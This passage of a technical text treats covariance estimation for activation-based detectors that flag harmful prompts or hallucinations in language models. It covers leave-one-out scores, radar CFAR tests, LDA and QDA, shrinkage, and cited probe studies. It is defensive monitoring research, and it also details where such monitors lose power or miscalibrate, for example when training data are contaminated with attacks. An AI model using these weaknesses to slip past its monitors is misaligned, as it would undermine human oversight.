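A training score can be converted into the score that the same example would have received as a new input, without refitting. Take the mean as known, let x be a training example's deviation from it, and let t = xᵀS⁻¹x be its training score, with the divisor n in S. Removing the example and keeping the divisor leaves the matrix S − xxᵀ/n. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of this simple form, gives

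(S − xxᵀ/n)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + S⁻¹xxᵀS⁻¹ / (n(1 − t/n)).

Multiplying by xᵀ on the left and x on the right turns the right-hand side into t + (t²/n)/(1 − t/n), which simplifies to

out-of-sample score = t / (1 − t/n).

The factor 1/(1 − t/n) corrects for the example's influence on its own score. Training scores average exactly d when the mean is known, and in high dimensions they lie close to that average. Substituting t = d gives d/(1 − d/n) = d/(1 − γ), which is the F law's mean for new inputs. The conversion also works for thresholds. In the running example, it changes the 99th percentile of the training scores from 4,244 to about 8,808, compared with 8,810 from the F law. The small difference comes from treating the mean as known.

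The derivation does not require Gaussian data. It also holds with a ridge, because replacing S with S + λI throughout changes none of the steps. With shrinkage toward a fixed matrix, the example has weight (1 − ρ)/n in the estimate instead of 1/n, so the denominator becomes 1 − (1 − ρ)t/n. A developer can therefore get n out-of-sample scores from one matrix inversion. The statistical package JMP (2020) plots such scores as "jackknife distances", with a separate limit from that for ordinary distances.

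The matrix must stay invertible after the example is removed. When d exceeds n and there is no ridge, each example lies outside the span of the others, so t equals n for every example and the formula divides by zero. A tiny ridge makes the result finite but numerically delicate. In the earlier spherical example with 1,000 prompts and λ = 0.00001, a new harmless input scored about 310 million. The matching training score is 999.997, so the result depends almost entirely on the small difference between that score and 1,000, which rounding error can easily destroy.

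Near-duplicates are a more common problem. Leave-one-out scores correct only for the influence of single examples, so if a training set contains fifty paraphrases of one refusal, removing one leaves the other forty-nine in the fit, and the removed example still gets a low score. Statisticians call this effect masking. Hardin and Rocke describe a small version in a constructed dataset of 75 points in three dimensions, where 14 outliers pulled the mean and covariance towards themselves so strongly that ordinary distances identified only one of them.

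### A simulation from 2022

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (International Conference on Computational Science, 2022), Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc measured the gap between training and new inputs directly. They drew n training points and n test points from the same Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the two groups' Mahalanobis distances. Most of their runs used d = 2,000, close to the 2,048 features of the image network they had in mind, with n = 5,000, 20,000 or 50,000.

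They summarised each gap with Welch's t statistic, the difference between two group means divided by its standard error. The beta and F laws predict this statistic without any simulation:

| n (d = 2,000) | γ | Measured gap, test against training | Gap from the beta and F laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 708 | 708 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 330 | 331 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 204 | 204 |

They repeated the n = 20,000 run with 1,000 of the features correlated at 0.5. The gap was again 330, as expected if the true covariance does not affect it.

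Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that an outlier must lie at an unsquared distance of more than 62 to stand out when n = 5,000, and more than 50 when n = 20,000. Training points lie at about 44.7. Both thresholds are close to the F law's prediction for the upper edge of the harmless test scores, 3.75 standard deviations above their mean. The study thus confirms the classical law at a size that matters for neural networks, although Maciejewski and colleagues present the effect as an empirical instability and don't use the law.

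To test detection, they moved outliers a distance of 8 from the harmless mean and compared them with harmless test points. Relative to the spread of the scores, the separation grew by only about a quarter between n = 5,000 and n = 50,000. The t statistic rose from 39 to 154, mostly because the larger run had ten times as many test points, which alone multiplies the statistic by about 3.2. Even with a perfect covariance, detection is hard at this distance, because a shift of 8 adds 64 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is 63.

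Another experiment used two harmless clusters and a pooled covariance S. At d = 2,000 with 1,000 training points per class, the Gaussian detector's AUROC fell to about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the two methods performed similarly. With 1,000 points per class, there are exactly as many examples as dimensions, and subtracting the two class means leaves S with a rank of at most 1,998. This is near the worst case for a Gaussian detector, so the result shouldn't be read as typical of d = 2,000.

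The minimum covariance determinant, a robust covariance estimator, made the gap between training and test distances larger, even with more than five examples per dimension. It uses a compact subset of the data and leaves out the rest to avoid contamination by outliers. In the version that Hardin and Rocke describe, the subset is little more than half the sample, so the ratio of dimensions to examples nearly doubles.

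The paper also reports a test on real images that separates two causes of low training scores. The features came from a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Averaged over the classes, the t statistic for the gap was 40.1 with a separate covariance for each class and 8.8 with a pooled covariance. Plain Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, gave 8.9. The gap that remains without a covariance must come largely from the network, which had learned from the training images. A detector on a frozen language model avoids this effect if the model never trained on the detector's prompts.

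### Constant false alarm rate tests in radar

Radar engineers worked on this problem decades before anyone studied it in neural networks. A radar receiver tests whether a vector of readings contains an echo from a target. Because the background noise changes with place and time, the receiver estimates the noise covariance from nearby readings that contain no target. The engineers wanted a test whose false alarm rate doesn't depend on the true noise covariance, called a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) test.

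Kelly derived such a test in 1986. For a known target direction p and a known mean, its statistic is

K = (pᵀS⁻¹x)² / ((pᵀS⁻¹p)(n + xᵀS⁻¹x)),

with complex conjugates where the readings are complex numbers, as they usually are in radar. Frontera-Pons, Pascal and Ovarlez (2014), in *Adaptive non-Zero Mean Gaussian Detection and Application to Hyperspectral Imaging*, give the false alarm rate for complex data as (1 − τ)^(n − d + 1), where τ is the threshold. The engineer solves for τ = 1 − α^(1/(n − d + 1)), which depends only on the target rate and the two counts. At d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, a 1% rate requires τ ≈ 0.0011.

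The term n + xᵀS⁻¹x is closely related to the leave-one-out identity. Kelly's likelihood ratio includes the reading under test in the covariance estimate, which makes that reading partly a training example. Dividing the term by n gives 1 + D²/n, the factor that converts an out-of-sample score into a training score.

A plain Mahalanobis detector also has the CFAR property, as long as its threshold comes from the F law. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) gives the equivalent result for complex data, where a beta prime law, which is a rescaled F, replaces the chi-squared law. The property still holds when the mean is estimated. Frontera-Pons and colleagues show that for the adaptive matched filter, a close relative of Kelly's test, estimating the mean removes one degree of freedom and slightly changes the threshold.

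The guarantee depends on conditions that a safety team would find hard to meet. Kelly's derivation requires at least as many training vectors as dimensions, as *Design of Customized Adaptive Radar Detectors in the CFAR Feature Plane* (2022) restates. It also requires the training data and the tested reading to share one covariance. *Impact of covariance mismatched training samples on constant false alarm rate detectors* (2020) finds that when the two covariances differ, Kelly's test keeps its false alarm rate in the special case where pᵀΣ⁻¹p is the same for both. Harmless prompts from a new group of users could easily violate that condition. The data must also be Gaussian, and Frontera-Pons and colleagues warn that the false alarm rate of the adaptive matched filter rises sharply when they aren't. Language-model activations often have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

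Radar engineers also run short of training data. *Modified GLRT signal detection algorithm* proposes two variants of Kelly's test for that situation. One adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which is the same operation as the ridge, and the other reduces the rank of the data.

### Ridge and shrinkage detectors

Adding a ridge λ to the covariance estimate removes the CFAR property. Without a ridge, rescaling the activations leaves D² unchanged, so Σ cannot affect the false alarm rate. But λ does not rescale with the data, so its effect depends on the size of the variances it is added to. The false alarm rate therefore depends on the true spectrum.

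When d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, new harmless inputs score about 310,000 on average if every true variance is 1, but about 154 with the steep spectrum used earlier (100 directions of variance 1, the rest 0.0001). A table of thresholds indexed only by d, n and λ therefore can't work for both. In the second case, the chi-squared cutoff of 4,309 is so high that the detector would almost never raise an alarm on a harmless input, the opposite of what happens without a ridge.

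The theory can still predict the mean and variance of a given detector's scores. The detector uses some matrix M in place of Σ⁻¹, for example (S + λI)⁻¹. If harmless activations are Gaussian and the error in the estimated mean is negligible, a new harmless input's score has mean tr(MΣ) and variance 2 tr(MΣMΣ), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is unknown, but these traces can be estimated far more accurately than Σ itself, because each adds up thousands of terms whose errors largely cancel.

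With a ridge, the leave-one-out identity converts the average training score into an estimate of the centre of the new scores. The average training score is the sum of lⱼ/(lⱼ + λ) over the sample eigenvalues lⱼ, which is about 133 in the steep example. The estimated centre is therefore 133/(1 − 0.133), or about 154, and the standard deviation of the new scores is about 17. The 99th percentile of the training scores is about 165, so a developer who used it as the threshold would get a false alarm rate of roughly 25%, which is much lower than without a ridge but still far above the 1% target.

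Robinson and Latimer cover a much wider class of detectors, in which the developer keeps the sample eigenvectors but may change the sample eigenvalues by almost any smooth rule. They use the general form of the Marchenko–Pastur law to estimate the variance of new data along each sample eigenvector. The centre is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by the detector's weight for that direction. The spread needs a further correction because new data are correlated across the sample eigenvectors. Robinson and Latimer prove that the score of a harmless input, minus the centre and divided by the spread, approaches a normal distribution as d and n grow together. In a simulation with 200 dimensions, 400 examples and 40 strong directions, the standardised scores were already close to normal.

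The theorem gives an exact limiting false alarm rate only for Gaussian data. For other light-tailed distributions, it gives an upper bound with unspecified constants, so a developer can't use it to set a threshold. The theorem also assumes that γ stays below 1, which excludes the 1,000-prompt example and many realistic safety datasets.

Even with Gaussian data, the normal limit is less accurate in the tail, where the threshold lies. When a hundred directions account for most of the variation in the score, as in the steep example, the distribution is skewed to the right. A threshold set from the normal distribution would then give about 1.6% false alarms instead of 1%. For a target of 0.01%, which a monitor that screens millions of prompts might need, the actual rate would be around 0.07%, seven times the target. Setting the threshold from leave-one-out scores or fresh harmless data avoids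 the normal approximation, but 1,000 examples provide almost no information about an event that should happen once in 10,000.

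## Detection power lost to covariance estimation

A detector can have exactly the intended false alarm rate and still be useless. For example, a detector that flags 1% of inputs at random has a 1% false alarm rate and catches 1% of attacks. Even when the threshold gives the intended false alarm rate, the share of harmful inputs that exceed it depends on how far their scores lie from those of harmless inputs, and estimation error in S reduces that separation.

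### The distance score

Take an attack that shifts activations by a fixed vector δ, of length Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and leaves their covariance unchanged. If the developer knows Σ, the shift raises the average D² by Δ², and harmless scores have a standard deviation of √(2d). With S in place of Σ, the shift raises the average by about Δ²/(1 − γ), which looks like an improvement. But the standard deviation grows faster, to √(2d)/(1 − γ)^(3/2), so the shift stands out by only

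Δ²√(1 − γ) / √(2d)

standard deviations.

The same expression holds for Hotelling's T² test, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to sample means. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, derived the power of that test when the dimension is large, and *Testing High Dimensional Mean Under Sparsity* (2015) restates their formula in a form that reduces to this expression. The noise term also matches the one in *Central limit theorem for Hotelling's T² statistic under large dimension* (2008).

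At d = 4,096, the standard deviation √(2d) is about 90.5, and a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold about 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. Catching half of the shifted inputs therefore requires Δ² of about 211, or Δ of about 14.5, even when Σ is known. At γ = 0.5, the required Δ rises to about 17.3. A developer who knew Σ and the direction of the shift could project each activation onto a single line, where Δ = 2.33 would be enough.

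These are the shares of shifted inputs that each detector would catch at a 1% false alarm rate, for Gaussian activations with d = 4,096:

| Shift Δ | Distance, Σ known | Distance, γ = 0.5 | Known direction, Σ known | Known direction, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 99.6% | 89% |
| 10 | 11% | 6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 15 | 55% | 27% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

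Most of the distance score's weakness comes from measuring distance across all 4,096 directions at once, which better covariance estimates cannot fix. If the examples were independent, the factor √(1 − γ) for the Mahalanobis baseline of Chen and colleagues is already 0.987, close to its maximum of 1.

### The Reed–Mallett–Brennan rule

The last column of the table involves a covariance estimate too, because the best linear score for a known shift is δᵀΣ⁻¹x and the developer has to replace Σ with S. Radar engineers judge such a filter by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared shift in its output divided by the output's variance. The ideal filter achieves Δ². Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, gives the distribution of the share that survives when the filter uses S. Its average is

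(n − d + 2) / (n + 1),

which equals one half at n = 2d − 3. This is the Reed–Mallett–Brennan rule: about 2d training samples cost half the signal-to-noise ratio, or 3 decibels. At d = 4,096 it takes 8,189 examples to do even that well. In large problems the average share is close to 1 − γ, so the filter performs as if the shift were Δ√(1 − γ) long.

Losing half the ratio reduces a shift of Δ = 3 to an effective 2.12, and detection at 1% false alarms falls from 75% to 42%. A complete detector can lose more than the filter alone, because it also has to estimate the noise level. In a 12-dimensional example with 24 training vectors, *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* (2021) reports a loss of roughly 4 decibels at 90% detection. The extra loss shrinks as the number of training vectors grows, so it should be small with thousands of examples.

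The rule assumes that the engineer knows the signal's direction exactly, that the training vectors are independent Gaussian noise with a known mean, and that their covariance matches that of the test noise up to a scale factor. The rule holds for any such covariance. A safety team rarely knows the direction in advance, so for them the rule is closer to a best case.

Even more detection power is lost when the training data are contaminated, meaning that they contain the signal themselves. Besson gives a version of the formula for this case. If 5% of a set of "harmless" prompts are really attacks with Δ = 10, the formula implies that a detector trained on them at n = 2d keeps about 15% of the signal-to-noise ratio instead of 50%. With unlimited data the same contamination would do no harm, because it would change the filter's length but not its direction. Labelling the attacks also avoids the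 problem, because a pooled covariance uses deviations from each class's own mean.

### Linear discriminant analysis

With labelled examples of both classes, LDA estimates the direction from the difference between the sample means, so it has noise from the means as well as from S. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out the limiting error rate as d and n grow together with γ below 1. For two Gaussian classes with a common covariance and n/2 examples each, their theorem gives

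error = Φ( −(Δ²/2) √(1 − γ) / √(Δ² + 4γ) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With perfect knowledge the error would be Φ(−Δ/2). For Δ = 3 and d = 4,096, the formula gives:

| Examples n, both classes | γ | LDA error | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 81,920 | 0.05 | 7.4% | 71% |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 8.2% | 68% |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 16.9% | 34% |
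| 4,551 | 0.9 | 34.4% | 6% |

Wang and Jiang also treat the two sources of noise separately. At γ = 0.5, a developer who knew Σ and estimated only the means would have an error of 8.7%, while one who knew the means and estimated only Σ would have an error of 14.4%. At this signal strength, estimating Σ therefore raises the error more than estimating the means does. The reverse is true for weak signals, because the noise in the means enters through the term 4γ, which dominates once it is much larger than Δ².

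Unequal class sizes add a bias. Suppose the 8,192 examples consist of nine harmless prompts for every harmful one. The estimated harmful mean is much noisier, so every input looks too far from it, and LDA with its standard cutoff misclassifies about 34% of harmful inputs and 11% of harmless ones. Wang and Jiang derive a correction to the cutoff that makes the two error rates equal, at about 20% in this example. A threshold set on held-out data would also remove the bias, but the error rate would still be higher than the 16.9% from a balanced sample, because changing the threshold doesn't reduce the noise in the estimated direction.

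### Why quadratic discriminant analysis needs more data

With 8,192 examples split evenly between two classes and d = 4,096, LDA can use all the examples to estimate the pooled covariance S, which is invertible at γ = 0.5. QDA has only 4,096 examples to estimate each class covariance. Subtracting the class mean limits each matrix to rank 4,095, so neither is invertible.

Even with twice the data, QDA would still be less accurate than LDA. In LDA the quadratic terms cancel, so errors in S affect only one direction. In QDA the two inverses have different errors, and the difference adds noise from all d directions. Let g be the ratio of dimension to examples within each class. If the true covariances are equal, this noise has a standard deviation of about √(4dg/(1 − g)³), which is 256 at d = 4,096 and g = 0.5. When the classes are a distance Δ = 3 apart, their average scores differ by only 36,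 so QDA has an error of about 47% even with the best cutoff. LDA has an error of about 11% on the same 16,384 examples. The extra noise in QDA falls to the level of the score's ordinary variation only at about d²/Δ² examples per class, or 1.9 million here, so the data it needs grow with the square of the dimension.

When the covariances differ, LDA loses information that QDA could use, but QDA often still does no better. In *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017), QDA with uncorrected covariances did worse than regularised linear methods at d = n/2, even on data with unequal covariances. *A Convex Optimization Approach to High-Dimensional Sparse Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) proves that when d is comparable to n or larger, no method can reliably match the ideal quadratic rule in every case, even when both means are known and both covariances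 are known to be diagonal.

A large difference in covariance can still be detectable after estimation. *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Moderate Dimension* (2018) simulates two classes with the same mean and covariances I and 2I. LDA can't separate these, while the ideal quadratic rule is almost perfect in high dimensions. With d = 4,096 and 8,192 examples per class, the difference D²₁ − D²₂ averages about 4,096 for the first class and 8,192 for the second, so the classes are far apart. The textbook cutoff, which comes from the determinants, is about 2,839, below both averages, so it would assign every input to the second class. A threshold set on held-out data would fix this.

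The evidence that a quadratic term helps on language-model activations is mixed. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. A linear probe reached 92.9% accuracy. Quadratic probes, with the quadratic term limited to rank 1, 2 or 4, reached between 88.9% and 94.7%, depending on the rank. These probes learned their weights directly from labels. The Gaussian version required shrinking each class covariance because there were fewer examples than dimensions (d = 4,096).

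### When ignoring correlations works better

A more drastic way to reduce the noise is to use a diagonal covariance. Statisticians call the resulting classifier the independence rule or naive Bayes. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared it with LDA, using the pseudo-inverse where S had no inverse. They looked at the worst case over a broad family of Gaussian problems in which the classes are at least a distance Δ apart. As d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of LDA goes to 50%, the same as guessing. The worst-case error of the independence rule stays at or below

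Φ( −Δ√K / (1 + K) ),

where K is the largest ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix that the family allows. For this it is enough that n grows faster than log d.

The independence rule works with so little data because each variance is easy to estimate and the rule does not combine millions of small covariance errors. The bound on its error rises with K. For Δ = 3, it is 6.7% at K = 1, 13% at K = 5, 19% at K = 10 and 38% at K = 100. Bickel and Levina also show that the guarantee fails if every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, because K then grows with d and the worst-case error is again 50%. The guarantee may well fail for activations too. The power-law spectrum used earlier, with exponent 1.2, has a largest eigenvalue about 21,600 times its smallest, and at that ratio the bound is close to 50%.

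Correlations can matter a great deal in practice, although a bad bound doesn't imply a bad result on a particular problem. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example where naive Bayes has an error of 30.9% and LDA 6.7%, both with all parameters known. That LDA error corresponds to Δ = 3, so by Wang and Jiang's formula, LDA with estimated parameters would have a lower error than even this ideal naive Bayes until γ reached about 0.85. But if Σ is a multiple of the identity, Wang and Jiang show that naive Bayes avoids the factor √(1 − γ) and always has a lower error than LDA.

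Bickel and Levina's theorem also assumes that the coordinates of the means shrink quickly enough for a developer to estimate them well from few examples. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that without such a condition, noise in thousands of uninformative coordinates can make the independence rule no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. It proposes selecting the informative coordinates first and applying the independence rule only to those, a remedy that *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) reviews.

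Other classifiers lie between LDA and the independence rule. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) treats the two as ends of a range, with LDA reached as the ridge λ goes to zero and the independence rule as λ goes to infinity, though the infinite ridge gives every coordinate the same variance.

### Hallucination probes

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares several points along this range on real activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It uses three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). For each model and dataset, they took activations at the last token, trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest. The table below shows AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations. The last column converts each AUROC to a detection rate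 by assuming that scores in both classes are normal with equal variance, so it is only a rough guide.

| Method | AUROC | Implied detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the difference between class means | 0.834 | 17% |
| LDA with a shrunken covariance | 0.920 | 37% |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 | 40% |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 | 51% |
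| Full whitening, then penalised logistic regression | 0.790 | 12% |

Whitening rescales the activations so that their sample covariance becomes the identity. In the original activations, a low-variance direction needs a large weight to affect the score, and the penalty discourages large weights. Whitening removes this protection against noisy low-variance directions by giving them the same sample variance as the rest.

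Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that difficulty estimating the covariance accounts for about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional probe and the best linear one. The figure is (0.920 − 0.834)/(0.952 − 0.834), where the one-dimensional probe scores 0.834, LDA with a shrunken covariance 0.920, and the best linear probe 0.952. The one-dimensional probe doesn't estimate a covariance, although the paper labels its results "Fisher", a name that usually means LDA. The 73% is therefore the share of the gap closed by using a shrunken covariance instead of none. It is good evidence that correlations between dimensions are useful and that LDA can exploit them after shrinkage. Measuring the loss from estimation error would require comparing LDA with and without shrinkage, or with more and less data, and the study does neither. On TruthfulQA, LDA without shrinkage was not possible, because each training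 set had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the hidden dimension of any of the three models.

Comparing penalties gives more direct evidence of noise. On the instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty raised the average AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. The size of the benefit is less certain for the base models, because the paper reports 0.928 for unpenalised logistic regression in one table and 0.950 in another.

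When Lee, Seo and Lim removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. A linear probe is expected to fail here because the two classes then have practically the same mean, so the result doesn't show that the other directions are useless. When the mean difference is present, the other directions improve detection because their correlations with it let LDA cancel some of the noise along that direction.

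The paired-example design also provides limited evidence about deployed detectors, because the models read factual and hallucinated answers supplied by the datasets instead of generating their own. In a pilot with 817 answers generated by an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance, and was almost perpendicular to the direction for generated answers. The learned detector therefore didn't transfer, though a probe trained on generated answers might still work. The directions for different datasets were also close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different question categories.

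### Factual correctness probes

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, ran the missing comparison, varying both the sample size and the shrinkage. They had three smaller models, with hidden dimensions from 2,048 to 3,072, answer trivia questions. They then appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to recognise whether that word correctly described the answer. They balanced the four combinations of correct or incorrect answer with "True" or "False", so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone reveals the label.

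For two of the models they fitted LDA without shrinkage on 20,000 examples and then on all 1.22 million:

| Model | γ with 20,000 | AUROC with 20,000 | γ with all data | AUROC with all data | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.557 | 0.0025 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10 | 0.599 | 0.0017 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The extra data closed 41% of the gap to the neural network for Llama and 25% for Qwen, though the Llama comparison also involves a change of layer. The losses at 20,000 examples are close to what the LDA formula predicts. With Δ calculated from the full-data AUROC, the formula gives 0.55 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen.

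By the same formula, most of the improvement should come from better estimates of the means, although Bhandari and colleagues attribute it to better estimates of the covariance. The Llama signal is very weak, with Δ around 0.4. At γ = 0.15, Δ² is about 0.17 and the noise term 4γ is about 0.61. Knowing Σ exactly would raise the predicted AUROC only from 0.549 to 0.553, while knowing the means exactly would raise it to about 0.60. A developer with a weak signal can therefore lose most of it at six or seven examples per dimension, even though covariance error alone has little effect there.

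With all the data, shrinkage made almost no difference. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates the shrinkage weight from the data, gave weights below 0.0001. These may be too small, because the 1.22 million examples come from only 20,000 questions, which makes the true γ higher than the nominal one. But a weight tuned on validation data doesn't depend on that count, and tuning changed the test AUROC by at most 0.01.

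Ignoring correlations reduced validation AUROC from between 0.61 and 0.77 without shrinkage to between 0.52 and 0.65 at full shrinkage, where LDA becomes the independence rule. The independence rule does better than LDA in Bickel and Levina's worst case, but the opposite result is expected with hundreds of examples per dimension and strongly correlated activations.

The neural network outperformed LDA on all three models even after the covariance was no longer a problem, whereas in the hallucination study a neural network and penalised logistic regression were within 0.002 of each other. The labels may explain part of the difference. If activations were just the sum of one component for a correct answer and another for the word "True", the two classes would have identical means and LDA couldn't separate them. A neural network could still combine the two components, and Bhandari and colleagues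 acknowledge that their network may do this. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that a linear detector would miss correctness itself.

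## Shrinkage estimators

Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with

(1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr S/d)I,

where I is the identity matrix, tr S/d is the average sample eigenvalue, and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and every eigenvalue moves the same fraction of the way towards the average.

In the running example, with d = 4,096, n = 8,192 and every true variance equal to 1, the sample eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. Shrinkage with ρ = 0.2 changes the largest to 0.8 × 2.91 + 0.2 = 2.53 and the smallest to 0.8 × 0.086 + 0.2 = 0.27. Each direction's weight in D² is the inverse of its eigenvalue, so the weight of the direction with the largest eigenvalue rises only from 0.34 to 0.40, while the weight of the direction with the smallest falls from 11.7 to 3.7. Both weights should be 1, so ρ = 0.2 is too small here, but it removes most of the excess weight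 on the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

Adding a ridge λI to S has almost the same effect as shrinkage. The shrunken matrix equals (1 − ρ)(S + λI) with λ = ρ(tr S/d)/(1 − ρ), so a detector with one shared covariance ranks inputs identically under either method, and only the scale of the scores differs. Unlike a fixed ridge, shrinkage with a fixed ρ adjusts to the scale of the activations.

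### How Ledoit and Wolf choose the weight

The standard formula for ρ comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They look for the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, which is the sum of the squared errors in all entries, divided by d. Two quantities determine it. One is a², the squared distance between Σ and the target, a multiple of the identity with the same average variance. The other is b², the expected squared distance between S and Σ. Since S is right on average, the cross term vanishes and the expected error is

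ρ²a² + (1 − ρ)²b²,

which is smallest at ρ = b²/(a² + b²). The first term is bias from the target and the second is sampling noise. The same ratio is also the fraction by which shrinkage reduces the expected error, so a small ρ means that linear shrinkage has little to offer by this measure.

a² and b² are unknown, but each is a single number and much easier to estimate than Σ. The squared distance between S and the target estimates a² + b². Ledoit and Wolf estimate b² separately. S is an average of n matrices, one per example, so the spread of those matrices around S indicates how uncertain the average is. The formula requires no labels, cross-validation or Gaussian assumption, and it gives an invertible matrix even when d exceeds n. Ledoit and Wolf also prove that, as d and n grow together, no other weighted combination of S and the identity has a lower expected squared error, even if its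 weights are chosen using Σ itself.

That guarantee concerns the entries of the covariance. The choice of ρ doesn't account for error in the inverse, the false alarm rate or detection power. Suppose one true variance is 100,000 and 4,095 others are 1. A 1% error in the large one adds 1,000,000 to the sum of squared errors, while doubling all the others adds only 4,095. The second error is far worse for a detector because it halves nearly every term in the score.

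### Steep spectra

A fixed ρ also works poorly with this spectrum. The average eigenvalue is about 25, so ρ = 0.2 raises each small eigenvalue from 1 to about 5.9, even if S is perfectly accurate. Harmless inputs then score about 700 on average instead of 4,096, and a detector with a chi-squared cutoff of 4,309 would almost never flag an input. A new threshold corrects the scale but can't restore differences among the small eigenvalues. A direction with variance 0.01 should have 100 times the weight of one with variance 1, but after shrinkage it has only 1.16 times as much.

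The Ledoit–Wolf formula gives a far smaller ρ for such a spectrum. For Gaussian data it works out to roughly

ρ ≈ (r + 1)/(n + r + 1),

where r is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension introduced earlier, as long as r is much smaller than d. Here r is about 1.1, so 1,000 examples give ρ ≈ 0.002. (The formula would give 0.2 only with about eight examples.) This causes the opposite problem. With 1,000 examples, S shows zero variance in 3,097 directions, and shrinkage assigns each of them ρ times the average eigenvalue. That comes to about 0.05, when the true variance is about 1.

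The table compares the assigned variance with the true average variance in those unmeasured directions for four spectra, with d = 4,096 and 1,000 Gaussian examples. The true averages come from the general Marchenko–Pastur equation.

| True eigenvalues | r | Ledoit–Wolf ρ | Variance assigned | True average variance | Assigned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
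| 100 equal to 1, the rest 0.0001 | 101 | 0.09 | 0.0023 | 0.00011 | 21 |
| Power law with exponent 1.2 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.000019 | 0.00018 | 0.10 |
| One of 100,000, the rest 1 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 1 | 0.05 |

The formula gives exactly the right ρ when the target is correct. Otherwise ρ can be ten or twenty times too large or too small, because it is determined by the large eigenvalues, while the detector depends mostly on the small ones. Heavy-tailed activations raise b² and therefore ρ, which would improve the last two rows and worsen the second. The last row is plausible, since a single direction carried 99.5% of the variance in the Qwen3-0.6B layer.

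More data reduces ρ further. At n = 8,192 the last spectrum gives ρ ≈ 0.00025, which raises the smallest sample eigenvalue only from 0.086 to about 0.092. New harmless inputs would still score nearly twice what they should. Without the one large direction, the same formula would give ρ ≈ 1 and remove almost all of the error.

### Standardised coordinates and diagonal targets

Many pipelines divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting anything. Without shrinkage this leaves D² unchanged, but with shrinkage it produces a different detector. Let V be the diagonal matrix of sample variances. Shrinking the covariance of the standardised data towards the identity gives the same distances as using

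(1 − ρ)S + ρV

on the original data. The target is now a diagonal matrix that keeps each coordinate's own variance. At ρ = 1 the result is the independence rule, whereas the identity target leads to plain Euclidean distance.

This solves the steep-spectrum problem if the high-variance direction coincides with one coordinate. V is then 100,000 for that coordinate and 1 for all the others, and ρ = 0.2 leaves the small variances at 1. If the direction is instead spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 25, so V is almost the same as the identity target and standardising doesn't help. Language models often have a few extreme coordinates, which favours the diagonal target, but a developer would have to check this for the layer in question.

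### Regularized discriminant analysis

With two or more classes, the pooled covariance is another possible target. Jerome Friedman's 1989 regularized discriminant analysis shrinks in two steps. The first replaces each class's covariance with a weighted average of itself and the pooled covariance. The second shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity, as above. Setting both weights to zero gives QDA. Full weight on the pooled covariance alone gives LDA, and full weight on both targets gives a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

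The first step helps when the pooled covariance is invertible but the separate ones are not, as in the earlier comparison of LDA and QDA. Friedman chose the two weights to minimise cross-validated classification error. This criterion is closer to a detector's purpose than error in the covariance entries, but it requires labelled harmful examples, and the weights that minimise overall error may not be the best at a 1% false alarm rate.

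### Nonlinear shrinkage

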